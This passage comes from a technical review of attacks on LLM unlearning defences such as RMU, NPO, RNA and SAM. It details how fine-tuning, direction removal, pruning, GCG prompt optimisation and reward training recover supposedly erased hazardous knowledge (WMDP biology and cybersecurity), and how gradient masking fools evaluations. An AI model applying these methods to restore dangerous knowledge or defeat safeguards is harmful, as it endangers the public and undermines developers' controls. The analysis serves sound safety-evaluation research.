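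Failed probes don't show that the knowledge is gone, although Li and colleagues had offered theirs as a sign of RMU's robustness. A model computes its answers from its weights each time it reads a question, and RMU's noise enters at layer 7, well before the answer would normally appear. Probes on layers 8 to 32 therefore read the results of a disrupted computation. Deeb and Roger (2024) also point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes can miss information that is present in the weights.

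The 31.8% and 64.7% figures are compatible because the answer is absent from the activations while the noise is on, but the weights can still produce it once the noise is off.

### NPO's smaller recovery

Every method except layer reading recovered less knowledge from NPO models than from RMU models. Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in this and suggest that gradient ascent, which NPO resembles, may be a promising way to remove knowledge. NPO would be a useful contrast to RMU if it did remove knowledge, but the evidence for that is mixed.

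NPO had already lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 points, and direction removal lowered it further, to 45.6%. A damaged model can fail to recover a subject because it can no longer answer questions of any kind. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes this pattern in versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Those whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little after retraining, while the RMU version regained an average of 27 points across biology and cybersecurity.

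The attack may also have been poorly suited to NPO. When the attack estimated directions from the unlearned model alone, NPO's biology score rose to 49.4%, higher than when the attack also used the original model. Removing a direction at a single layer never raised NPO or DPO above about 38%, which suggests that their changes are spread over many layers. NPO's lower scores show that these attacks recovered less. It is harder to tell how much knowledge NPO had erased, especially since training on a thousand examples restored all of it.

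### Training on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on forbidden material may teach it the answers again rather than recover knowledge it retained. Deeb and Roger designed a test to avoid this problem. They split independent facts into two groups, T and V, and unlearned both. The attacker then trains the model on T and tests it on V. If the facts in T don't help in guessing those in V, any knowledge of V must have survived unlearning.

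Their standard is strict. Suppose the answer to a question had been different, for example that an organisation was founded in 1949 and not 1948. Full removal means that the unlearned weights would give no clue as to which. In the notation of information theory, with Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning method,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so accuracy on V serves as an estimate.

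Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama-3-8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts came from MMLU, a list of dated historical events, and WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They ran unlearning on plain statements of the facts, then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. For RMU and two other methods, accuracy on V after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. They also attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

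The 88% is the model's accuracy after recovery divided by the original model's accuracy, without subtracting what the unlearned model could already do. If the original scored 64% and recovery raised the unlearned model from 30% to 56%, the ratio would be 88%, but only 76% of the lost accuracy would have been recovered. A model that guessed at random, scoring 25%, would have a ratio of 39%.

Two further experiments show that the test can distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, at least in simple cases. The team invented names and birth years, so no model could have learned them beforehand. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The team also built a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned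 some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. Retraining raised the accuracy of the RMU models from 26.7% to 49.8% on biology and from 28.7% to 54.6% on cybersecurity, recovering 62% and 90% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. The biology model had lost nearly 20 points on MMLU, which may have limited its recovery.

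They also offer an explanation for why recovery is so quick. A model's representations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along most others. Unlearning mainly changes the few dominant ones, and their simplified analysis predicts how much of the change retraining undoes along each:

share undone ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant (unrelated to RMU's scaling coefficient). If retraining undoes 95% of the change along one direction, it undoes only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Other text shares the high-variance directions, so a few retraining steps on nearly any related material would reverse much of the unlearning.

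### Recovery or re-teaching

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that some evaluations teach the model the information they are meant to recover. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about other authors, though it had never been trained on information about them, so the questions must contain patterns that help a model guess.

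WMDP has such patterns too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on its biology questions. An attack that taught a model to do this could raise its score by about 20 points without recovering any knowledge of biology.

The objection is strongest against fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. It applies to Deeb and Roger's tests, because their invented birth years are all the same length and so can't show whether a model has learned to pick long answers. It also applies to the NPO and DPO fine-tuning results in the table above. For RMU, Łucki and colleagues trained on ordinary text, which gives the model no practice with answer options. Ten such examples are unlikely to account for a rise to 61.6%, well above what a model could score by always picking the longest option. Feng and colleagues attribute the 62.4% to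 five examples from the retain set, but those five came from the forget set, so that result is more open to their criticism than they realised.

The objection about re-teaching barely applies to direction removal, which involves no training, changes no weights and only deletes part of each activation. The directions come from averages over questions that aren't in WMDP, and random directions don't have the same effect. Pruning does change the model, but only by deleting weights, and its score of 54.0% exceeds the longest-option score by less than direction removal's does.

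Feng and colleagues apply the same argument to optimised prompts. They estimate that a 100-token prefix can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to store 55% of the biology answers. A prefix of that length could therefore store answers, though enhanced GCG's search used only six of the questions.

Their other criticism, about answer formats, applies to every figure in the table. Under enhanced GCG, the RMU model scored 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as its answer, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Without an attack, the RMU model wrote 10.6% of the answers correctly and the original model 59.7%, so the attack recovered 32% of the lost accuracy on written answers, less than half the share it recovered on letters. They didn't test direction removal with written answers.

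### Models that never learned the subject

The best control for re-teaching rests on a principle from *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) that harmless fine-tuning shouldn't restore forgotten content in a model retrained without that content. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on text from which they had filtered documents related to biological threats. The filtered models are close to the retrained model this principle describes. The filter was deliberately broad and discarded about 8% of the documents for the main stage of training.

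They then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on biological threats didn't change, but models trained on unfiltered text and then protected with circuit breakers, which extend RMU, quickly regained their scores. Harmless training raised scores only in models that had previously learned the knowledge. They used versions of WMDP designed to limit shortcuts, so better guessing is a less likely explanation for the recovery than it would be on the full benchmark.

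The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on text about the forbidden subject, even after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of WMDP's forget papers. By contrast, ten examples of general biology were nearly enough for RMU models to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues report a result that supports Feng and colleagues. They optimised changes to the filtered models' activations on 32 questions. The attack was surprisingly effective on other multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to evaluate each answer without seeing the alternatives. They suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

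They did not test RMU, so the comparison with RMU involves different models and training settings. Since they published the models, someone could apply RMU to the unfiltered one, then give it and a filtered model the same ten examples.

### A reward in place of the answer

LUNAR is another unlearning method that redirects representations. It retrains a single weight matrix so that forbidden questions lead to an "I don't know" reply. A 2026 forum post reports an attack on LUNAR in which the model writes several replies to each question, and a program rewards those that share enough words with the correct answer. Training then makes the rewarded replies more likely, without ever giving the model a target answer to copy.

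Before the attack, the model answered about 5% of the forgotten questions correctly on the first try and about 30% when given sixteen tries. After five passes of training, first-try accuracy rose to 60%. The weights changed mostly in layers before the one LUNAR had edited, as if the model had learned to bypass the edit. Direction removal recovered every answer when the original weights were available and 45% when they were not.

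A reward can strengthen only outputs the model already writes at least occasionally, so this attack adds less new knowledge than training on the answers would. However, the reward still gives the model information about which guesses are right, and the post mentions no held-out questions. The experiment used one Llama-2-7B model and a synthetic set of legal contracts. The result is at most an analogy for RMU, and the post's author warns that real knowledge may be harder to recover.

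### From surviving knowledge to hidden prompts

All this evidence makes it very likely that RMU leaves the knowledge in the model, which gradient masking requires. It doesn't show that a user can recover the knowledge with a prompt, because direction removal may produce activations that no string of tokens can produce, and fine-tuning produces a different model. The 64.7% figure therefore couldn't establish that any prompt would work, but tests with prefixes and edited questions have shown that some do on Zephyr-7B.

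The success of fine-tuning also doesn't show that RMU's gradients can reliably guide a prompt attack. Fine-tuning uses gradients with respect to the weights, and if the training text is general biology or maths, the noise may be mostly off when the model computes those gradients. A prompt attack needs gradients with respect to the tokens of a forbidden question while the noise is on.

The results suggest that those gradients could fail in the later layers. While the noise is present, these layers make almost no use of the information ε carries about the question. An edit that slightly improved ε might then not make the right answer more likely, in which case a loss based on the final answer would give the search little guidance. That would help explain why enhanced GCG, whose loss stops at layer 7, succeeded on an RMU model, but nobody has compared the gradients of the two losses on the same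 prompt.

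## Defences that train with noise or smooth the loss

Because fine-tuning and direction removal easily recover an RMU model's knowledge, researchers have changed the unlearning training. Some add noise during training, and others look for weights where small changes are less likely to undo the unlearning. A new defence may make the knowledge harder to recover, or it may only make the attacker's gradients less useful in a different way. In either case, the defence could pass an evaluation that reuses old attacks.

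### Forbidden words as accidental triggers

RMU models often fail on harmless questions that contain a word from the unlearned subject. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, measured this on MMLU by replacing one wrong option in each question with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. The RMU model's score fell from 56.8% to 47.3%, while the original Zephyr-7B's score rose from 58.4% to 59.8%.

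The team compares this to a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons the training data so that a model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. RMU's forget loss has a similar effect by accident, because it teaches the model to respond to forbidden tokens with the vector c·u, even when the rest of the prompt is harmless.

Their remedy is random noise augmentation (RNA), which changes only the retain loss:

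retain loss with RNA = average over tokens t of the retain text of ‖h(t) − (h₀(t) + δ)‖²

Here δ is a random vector with mean zero and variance ν in every coordinate. Training against slightly noisy targets is meant to make the model less sensitive to the disturbance from a stray forbidden word. The noise is present only during training, so the finished model is deterministic and an attacker has no randomness to average over.

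For RMU, the effect of this noise is more limited than the description suggests. Averaged over δ, the loss for one token is

‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² + ν·d

where d is the number of coordinates. The second term doesn't depend on the weights, so on average the noisy loss has the same gradient as RMU's ordinary retain loss, and the same best solution. RNA can change an RMU model only by making individual training steps more erratic, which can still affect where a run of 500 steps ends.

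The paper's theoretical guarantee rests on a different assumption, that the finished model's own representations contain random noise. Let η be the variance of the disturbance from a forbidden word, and let r be the length of the loss gradient with the word present divided by its length without it. The probability that RNA cancels the harm is then

probability ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) × arctan[√(η/ν) ÷ (1 + r)]

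This cannot exceed one half. The derivation also mistakenly combines independent noise terms as 1 + r instead of √(1 + r²). With η = ν and r = 1, the published formula gives 35% and the corrected one gives 30%. Both figures apply only to a model that runs with noise.

RNA helped with the virus name, raising the RMU model's score on the altered questions from 47.3% to 52.3% and recovering 5 of the 12.5 points that separated that model from the original. But when Dang and colleagues tried other forbidden phrases of four different lengths from the forget text, RMU models with RNA did slightly worse than those without it at every length. On Llama-3-8B the gain with the virus name was larger, from 34.4% to 47.3%, but the average WMDP score also rose, from 31.4% to 34.6%, so weaker unlearning may account for part of the gain.

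### RNA under attack

RNA is mainly meant to keep a model's answers to harmless questions stable, and some of the attacks in the paper test only that. One attack uses GCG to add tokens that make a model answer MMLU questions wrongly. This lowered accuracy to 40.3% for the original model, 33.6% for the RMU model and 40.3% for RMU with RNA. The attacker here wants wrong answers to harmless questions, so the results don't show whether anyone can recover forbidden knowledge.

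Other attacks do test recovery. These are the scores on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.5%:

| Attack | RMU | Recovered share | RMU with RNA | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | – | 30.5% | – |
| Enhanced GCG | 30.9% | 8% | 42.8% | 36% |
| Direction removal | 64.0% | 99% | 59.4% | 85% |
| Pruning | 57.7% | 81% | 56.8% | 77% |

RNA seems to have made the model easier to attack with prompts and slightly harder to attack through its activations. Gradient masking in plain RMU could produce this pattern if RNA softened the switch that turns on the noise. In the toy switch described earlier, lowering the steepness from 20 to 5 makes the slope at the starting point about 800,000 times larger, which would give a gradient-guided search a much stronger signal to follow.

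The other methods in the same experiment make this explanation doubtful. Adding RNA made Adaptive RMU, which scales the target vector to the length of the original representations, harder to attack, and its score under enhanced GCG fell from 43.9% to 34.6%. The score rose from 32.2% to 49.7% for one version of NPO and fell from 52.9% to 32.4% for another. Large changes in both directions look more like ordinary variation between searches, since the 24 prefixes that Łucki and colleagues compared on a single model also varied widely. Repeating the searches on each model would show how much of RMU's 12-point change came from RNA.

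Enhanced GCG, a prompt attack, raised the plain RMU model's score by only 2.9 points in 1,500 steps, but direction removal showed that the model had retained nearly all the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. An evaluator who ran only the prompt attack might have called the model robust.

Dang and colleagues also added random noise to the input of layer 8, directly after the unlearned layer, and measured how much the layer's behaviour changed on forbidden text. It changed much less in the unlearned models than in the original one. This lower sensitivity, which might suggest flattened gradients, appeared with both RMU and the preference-based methods, including NPO. Enhanced GCG works fairly well on NPO, so a less sensitive layer 8 doesn't by itself stop the attack.

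RNA gave no protection against fine-tuning. Models trained with it relearned the forbidden material faster than ordinary unlearned models, and generally recovered more when fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The researchers say that RNA does not erase knowledge. It partly fixes the model's behaviour on harmless prompts but leaves RMU's main weakness in place.

### Weights in a flat region

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* applies it to the forget loss, which is low when unlearning has worked. If θ stands for all the model's weights and δ for a change to them, training minimises

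(highest forget loss at any θ + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ) + λ × retain loss at θ

Finding the worst δ exactly would take too long, so each training step uses an approximation. The program computes the gradient g of the forget loss, moves the weights a distance ρ along it, and computes the gradient again at the new point. It then returns to the original weights and uses the second gradient to update them. For small ρ, the first term is approximately

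forget loss at θ + ρ‖g‖

SAM penalises large gradients with respect to the weights. A fine-tuning attacker who trains the forget loss back up follows the same gradient in the opposite direction, so a smaller gradient slows the start of the attack. A smaller gradient could mean that the weights must move further to recover the knowledge, or only that the first few steps are less informative. If the gradient is merely smaller, an optimiser that rescales its steps, such as Adam, would largely compensate.

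The region that SAM checks is also very small. The researchers set ρ, the total distance across all the weights, to 0.01. If an attacker's first step changes each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001, a plausible amount for Adam, the total distance is 0.00001 × √7,000,000,000, or about 0.84, more than 80 times ρ. Any protection must therefore come from flatness well outside the region that SAM checked. The researchers' plots show a smoother loss around the unlearned model, but only along two random directions, and a fine-tuning attack doesn't move in a random direction.

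The relearning experiments used small samples of the WMDP biology forget text and one pass of training. The paper reports one minus accuracy, converted here to accuracy on the biology questions:

| Model | No attack | 20 examples | 60 examples | MMLU, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 42% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 57% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 60% | 57% |

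SAM clearly slowed the recovery of the NPO model, but fine-tuning on 60 examples still restored about three quarters of its lost accuracy. SAM made little difference to RMU. The researchers attribute this to RMU changing only layers 5, 6 and 7, while a fine-tuning attack can change every layer. Extending SAM's weight changes to layers 1 to 7 helped somewhat. The scores are averages over five random samples of training text. This is fair for comparing defences, but a real attacker could fine-tune a model on each sample and keep the best one.

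### Flat in the weights, steep in the inputs

A prompt attack changes the input, not the weights, so it depends on how the loss changes with the input. The loss can be flat with respect to the weights but steep with respect to the input. For example, suppose a model multiplies one weight w by one input x. The slope of its output is x with respect to the weight and w with respect to the input. If w = 100 and x = 0.01, changing the weight by 0.01 changes the output by 0.0001, while changing the input by the same amount changes the output by 1.

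Robustness to weight changes and robustness to input changes are somewhat connected. A small change to a token's vector can have the same effect on the first layer's output as a small change to that layer's weights, so a model that tolerates every small weight change must also tolerate some small input changes. Earlier studies found that smoothing weights can help image classifiers withstand adversarial examples. But replacing one token with another usually changes the vector by a large amount, and a prefix of many tokens can move the model far outside any region that SAM made flat.

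*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* reports that NPO with SAM lost none of its unlearning effect under enhanced GCG, whereas ordinary NPO lost much of it. Randomised smoothing, which averages the forget loss over random changes to the weights, did equally well. These results would be encouraging if the attack had been designed for the smoothed models, but the paper used the existing attack and describes no changes to its loss, layers or starting points. An adaptive attack would have required at least checking that those choices still suited the defence.

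In the printed examples, the same prefix appears before the questions for both ordinary NPO and NPO with SAM. If the search ran only on the ordinary model, then NPO with SAM was tested only on a transferred prompt, without using its own gradients. A failed transfer would be weak evidence of robustness. Searching separately on each model would remove this doubt.

General damage to the model may also explain why the attack failed. NPO with SAM had lost about 16 points on MMLU. In one printed example, it answered a biology question by repeating a single letter, with and without the prefix. But the attack still worked on ordinary NPO, which had a similar MMLU score, so damage alone can't explain the difference.

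The researchers' explanation is that smoothing changes the model's next-token probabilities more in the first few tokens of the reply, where ordinary NPO leaves them close to the original model's. A prompt search would then have more to undo before the answer could begin, and might need more steps even if its gradients were perfectly informative. An evaluator could look for masking by comparing gradient-chosen tokens with random ones on the smoothed model. The same test on RMU with SAM would be more relevant here, because the paper's prompt-attack results cover only NPO and its smoothed versions.

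SAM and RNA are both forms of smoothing, but SAM slowed relearning and RNA sped it up. SAM is applied to the forget loss and is meant to make unlearning hard to reverse, while RNA is applied to the representations of ordinary text. Describing a defence as smooth is therefore of little use to an evaluator unless it is clear which loss is smooth and with respect to what.

### Cruder optimisers

An optimiser is the procedure that uses information about the loss to update a model's weights. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the existing unlearning losses and changed only the optimiser. They found that optimisers with less precise information often produced unlearning that was harder to undo.

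One way to discard information is to keep only the sign of each entry in the update, so that every weight moves up or down by the same amount. A more drastic way is to compute no gradient at all. A zeroth-order optimiser picks random directions u₁ to u_q in the space of weights and measures the loss a short distance μ to either side of the current point θ:

estimated gradient = average over i of [loss(θ + μuᵢ) − loss(θ − μuᵢ)] ÷ 2μ × uᵢ

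The optimiser moves towards whichever side has the lower loss. The gradient estimate is very noisy because it uses only a few directions for billions of weights. On average, it points along the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the mean over the surrounding neighbourhood. The method is therefore closely related to the randomised smoothing that had helped NPO.

Training a model this way doesn't mask its gradients. The finished model is still differentiable, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through it however it was trained. Masking would require the optimiser to have reached weights where those gradients happen to be misleading. Lang and colleagues do find that it reaches a different region of weights. Unlearning scores stayed stable when they gradually blended an Adam-trained model with one trained with gradient signs, but not when the second model came from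 the zeroth-order optimiser. That comparison doesn't test whether gradients with respect to a prompt are useful.

Their robustness tests change the weights as well. In one, they fine-tuned the unlearned models on 40 examples from the WMDP forget text. The zeroth-order models had the weakest unlearning before the attack, but resisted recovery better as training continued, for both RMU and NPO. A hybrid that alternates between Adam and the zeroth-order optimiser gave a better balance and beat SAM in these tests.

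The other test is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. If unlearning changed a weight only slightly, rounding can give it the same value it would have had without unlearning. The team rounded the weights of models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books to 4 bits, and the unlearning held up well in the zeroth-order models. Rounding doesn't use gradients, so masked gradients can't explain that result. This is evidence that at least some of the benefit is real, although rounding isn't a deliberate attempt to recover what was unlearned.

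With RMU, hybrid and zeroth-order training considerably reduce general ability. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 53.3 on three tests of this ability. RMU trained with Adam averaged 53.4, the hybrid version 48.9 and the zeroth-order version 41.5. The zeroth-order model lost over a fifth of the original score, so general damage may account for some of its resistance.

Incomplete unlearning also complicates the comparison. On TOFU, an NPO model trained with the zeroth-order optimiser still gave the correct answers a probability of 30.4%, compared with 14.8% for a model that had never trained on the fictional authors and zero for NPO with Adam. The later attack on the zeroth-order model therefore had less forgotten knowledge to recover. This objection does not apply to the hybrid, which cut the probability to zero and kept general performance high.

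### When fine-tuning is the attack

A defence could also mask gradients against fine-tuning, by making the gradients with respect to the weights unhelpful at the starting point even though weights that restore the knowledge lie close by. Two defences for models with published weights were meant to do more than mask gradients.

Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, introduced RepNoise, which pushes the representations of harmful text towards random noise throughout the network. It resembles RMU, but aims to remove the information that a later fine-tuning run would build on, and it works at many layers instead of one. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took a more direct approach with a method called TAR. During training, the program repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the starting weights so that the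 attacks achieve less:

total loss = average over simulated attacks of harm loss(weights after the attack) + λ × retain loss(weights before it)

The harm loss is high when an attack has restored the unwanted ability. SAM accounts for one tiny step by the attacker, while TAR accounts for a whole series of them. However, TAR can only prepare a model for the kinds of attack it simulates.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested both defences and found that their apparent strength depended heavily on details of the test. Repeating a fine-tuning attack with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples, could give very different results. Modest changes to the training settings or code could also let an attack succeed that had failed in the original evaluation.

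An unstable result is much worse for the defender than for the attacker. If an attack succeeded with one seed in four, an evaluation with a single seed would miss it 75% of the time, and one with five seeds would still miss it 24% of the time. The attacker needs only one success and can discard the failed runs, so the best result over many seeds and settings measures the risk better than the average does.

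The simplest explanation for these reversals is that the original attacks were poorly tuned, because the successful ones were ordinary fine-tuning with different settings. Gradient masking near the starting weights is also possible. Training against a fixed set of simulated attacks could shape the weights so that the first steps of a familiar attack make little progress, while a different learning rate or order of examples moves the weights out of the region where this happens. Changing the seed can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing gradient steps with random ones at the starting weights would be a better test, as it would for circuit breakers.

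## The published evidence scored against the checklists

The table scores four bodies of evidence against the tests that image researchers developed. The first column covers Li and colleagues' two-question GCG experiment on Yi-34B. The second covers Łucki and colleagues' prompt attacks and text edits on Zephyr-7B, and the third covers Diamant and colleagues' three-attack comparison. The last combines two defences: RNA, which trains against noisy targets, and SAM, which smooths the forget loss.

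In the first five rows, "met" means that a study made the comparison, and the cell also gives the outcome. "Not reported" means that the paper gives no such result. Łucki and colleagues published their code and Diamant and colleagues used it, so a reader might find a missing setting in that code, but not a result that nobody measured.

| Test | Original RMU test | Enhanced GCG study | 2026 stress test | RNA and SAM |
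|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1: one-step attacks beat iterative ones | Not reported: iterative only | Not reported: iterative only | Not reported: iterative only | Not reported: iterative only |
| Sign 2: black-box attacks beat white-box ones | Not reported: GCG was the only prompt attack | Met informally: simple prompts failed, prefixes worked. No sign of masking | Met: GCG led on biology, near tie on cybersecurity. No sign, but weak black-box attacks | Not reported |
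| Sign 3: unlimited attacks fall short | Not reported: no embedding attack | Not reported: no embedding attack | Not reported: no embedding attack | Not reported: no embedding attack |
| Sign 4: random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | Not reported | Met: blind edits achieved little. No sign, but a small search | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sign 5: a larger budget does not help (also the rising-budget requirement) | Not reported: 20 tokens only | Not reported: no scores by length | Not reported: no scores by length | Not reported |
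| Stated threat model | Met: users of a served model | Met: full access, plus the original model | Not met: access labelled, attacker's budget left open | Met for fine-tuning (SAM); RNA mainly concerns harmless prompts |
| Adaptive attack | Not met: standard GCG | Met: designed around RMU's noise | Met for RMU only, by reusing that attack | Not met: same attack, no changes for the new defence |
| Appropriate objective | Not met: rewards a target phrase | Met: matches the original model's representations | Met for RMU; layers unchecked for other methods | Met for RNA on RMU; unchecked for SAM |
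| Evidence of convergence | Not reported | Not reported: no loss curve | Not reported: no step count | Not reported |
| Several restarts | Not reported | Met: 24 prefixes compared | Not reported: two stages, one score | Not reported |
| Transfer | Not reported | Met: edits carried over to Mixtral | Not reported | Not reported: SAM's examples share a prefix with plain NPO |
| Gradient-free search | Not reported | Met: edits guided by activations | Not met: mostly fixed scripts | Not reported |
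| Random baseline for gradient-chosen tokens | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### The cells that matter most

The original test met neither the adaptive-attack requirement nor the objective requirement, so its failure to find a working prompt is weak evidence that none exists. The enhanced GCG study met both requirements and found working prompts.

Prompt length also changed between those two tests. The original attack optimised 20 tokens, while Łucki and colleagues set a minimum of 100. They did so because Thompson and Sklar had found that strings of about that length worked best, but that finding came from models trained to refuse. Diamant and colleagues used the same minimum, so it is unclear whether enhanced GCG would still work on RMU with 20 tokens. If it wouldn't, the original attack may have failed partly because its string was too short to deal with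 several trigger words.

The doubtful cells for the stress test are convergence and restarts. Diamant and colleagues ran the search in two stages "to mitigate sensitivity to initialization", so they knew the starting point mattered. But they report only one score per model, so their 36.4% on RMU could be a typical result for this attack or an unlucky one.

A result outside these four columns shows the second sign for RMU. Human testers who saw only text beat standard GCG on an RMU version of Llama-3-8B, though they had far more time and were far less constrained than GCG.

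The most serious gap is the empty row for a random baseline at the bottom of the table, because that baseline would directly measure whether the gradients help. A simple first step could use Diamant and colleagues' search, which made a gradient-guided substitution 70% of the time and deleted, inserted or swapped tokens the other 30%. Logging which kinds of change lowered the loss would give only a rough idea of what the gradient contributed, because deleting a token is a different kind of edit from replacing it with a random one.

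### Tests that seem to be missing for RMU

Nobody seems to have published gradient sizes for a model before and after RMU. To compare them, an evaluator would use the same loss and the same prompts on both versions of Zephyr-7B, and compute the gradient with respect to the prompt's tokens.

The loss should not by itself shrink this gradient. If the model gives the target token probability p, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. The perplexities that Łucki and colleagues report for the original model's own continuations imply a typical p of about 0.67 in the original model and 0.0004 in the RMU model. The slopes are then about −0.33 and −1, so the gradient at the output is roughly three times as large in the RMU model. If it is smaller than the original model's gradient when it reaches the prompt, the layers in between must have reduced it. Measuring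 the gradient at each layer would show where.

A small gradient wouldn't be enough to show masking, because GCG uses only the gradient's ranking of candidate replacements. That ranking has to be compared with the random baseline. For each of 100 WMDP questions, an evaluator could try 512 replacements chosen by the gradient and 512 chosen at random, and record how much each changes the true loss. That takes 102,400 runs of the model, compared with 256,000 for one ordinary GCG search. Doing this for both RMU and NPO, with both the target-phrase loss and the representation loss, would still take fewer runs than two searches.

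If the gradient's choices beat random ones on NPO under both losses, but on RMU only under the representation loss, then RMU would have masked the gradients of the old loss, and the representation loss would have avoided the masking. If the gradient's choices also beat random ones on RMU under the old loss, the mismatched objective would be the better explanation for GCG's failure. The evaluator should repeat the comparison at several points during a search, because a gradient can be useless at the start and useful later.

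Several other tests also seem to be missing:

- success plotted against prompt length, with more steps allowed for longer prompts, and against the number of steps at a fixed length;
- standard GCG scored on all the WMDP biology questions for RMU, NPO and DPO, which would give the attack behind the original claim a recovered share;
- an unlimited embedding attack on RMU, scored on questions that the search didn't use;
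- prompts optimised on the original model and then tried on its RMU version.

In the first test, a curve that flattens on RMU would mean little unless the curve for a model without injected noise kept rising.

### Ordinary GCG on BLADE

New unlearning methods still come with GCG tests, and how much a failed attack is worth depends on the method. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, describe a method that makes a model uncertain about each token of the forgotten text and repairs its other knowledge as it goes. Its forget loss is

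forget loss = average over tokens of max(0, τ × log V − H)

H is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of uncertainty. V is the vocabulary size, so log V is the maximum entropy. τ is 0.7. With a vocabulary of 128,000, training stops raising the model's uncertainty at a token once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 3,800 options.

Beyond that point the gradient of the forget loss is exactly zero. This isn't gradient masking, because an attacker doesn't use the training loss. The attacker uses the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, which still has a nonzero gradient when the model is uncertain. BLADE also adds no noise to internal representations, so ordinary GCG is a more reasonable test for it than for RMU.

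Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran a small test on versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of the TOFU questions about fictional authors. They used GCG to optimise a 20-token suffix for 200 steps, on 25 questions with one random seed. An attack succeeded if the reply's ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was at least 50%. GCG succeeded on none of the 25 questions for the 1% version of BLADE and on two for each of the 5% and 10% versions. Zero out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%. The paper lists GCG among its black-box attacks, although the search ran on the unlearned model and used its gradients.

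The results for other methods suggest that the attack was weak. These are the figures for the 5% versions, where "stock prompts" are two fixed phrasings that press the model to answer:

| Method | Average overlap, no attack | Average overlap after GCG | Success with stock prompts | Success with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 5% | 21% | 2% | 8% |
| RMU | 42% | 26% | 25% | 12% |
| NPO | 31% | 37% | 13% | 32% |
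| SimNPO | 74% | 32% | 55% | 28% |

On SimNPO, GCG did worse than no attack. Without an attack, the model's replies overlapped heavily with the correct answers, and adding the optimised suffix more than halved the overlap. The GCG figures come from only 25 questions, but the 27-point gap between stock prompts and GCG is about three times the standard error, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

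RMU shows the same pattern less strongly. Fixed prompts succeeded twice as often as an attack with gradients, which matches the second sign of masking, but the gap is only about twice its standard error. A poor search is a simpler explanation for both the RMU and SimNPO results, because SimNPO injects no noise and has a larger gap.

BLADE's average overlap rose under GCG, although few replies passed the 50% threshold. Some knowledge may have come back, or the suffix may have turned gibberish into ordinary sentences, which share common words with almost any answer. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues note that BLADE sometimes produces meaningless tokens when asked about forgotten material, so the second explanation is plausible. Running the same attack on a model that never trained on these authors would help distinguish the two explanations.

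### GCG as a compression test

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a way to prepare a model for unlearning during training, rather than editing the finished model. Each source of text activates a set of shared neurons and a small set of its own, called a sink. Facts found in only one source tend to collect in that source's sink. To unlearn the source, the developer stops using its sink.

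They trained a one-billion-parameter model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, and a second model on the web text alone. They then used GCG to look for prompts that made each model reproduce passages from the books word for word. The score was

compression ratio = length of the reproduced passage ÷ length of the shortest prompt found

If a 25-token prompt produces a 100-token passage, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 4, and the model must have supplied much of the text itself. With the Harry Potter sink turned off, the ratios were comparable to those of the model that had never seen the books.

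Ordinary GCG suits this test better than it suits RMU. The attack's loss rewards reproducing the passage, which is also the criterion for success, so there is no objective mismatch. Switching off neurons also adds no noise for the gradients to pass through. The model trained without the books provides a control that studies of RMU lack, because it shows what an attack can extract when there is nothing to recover.

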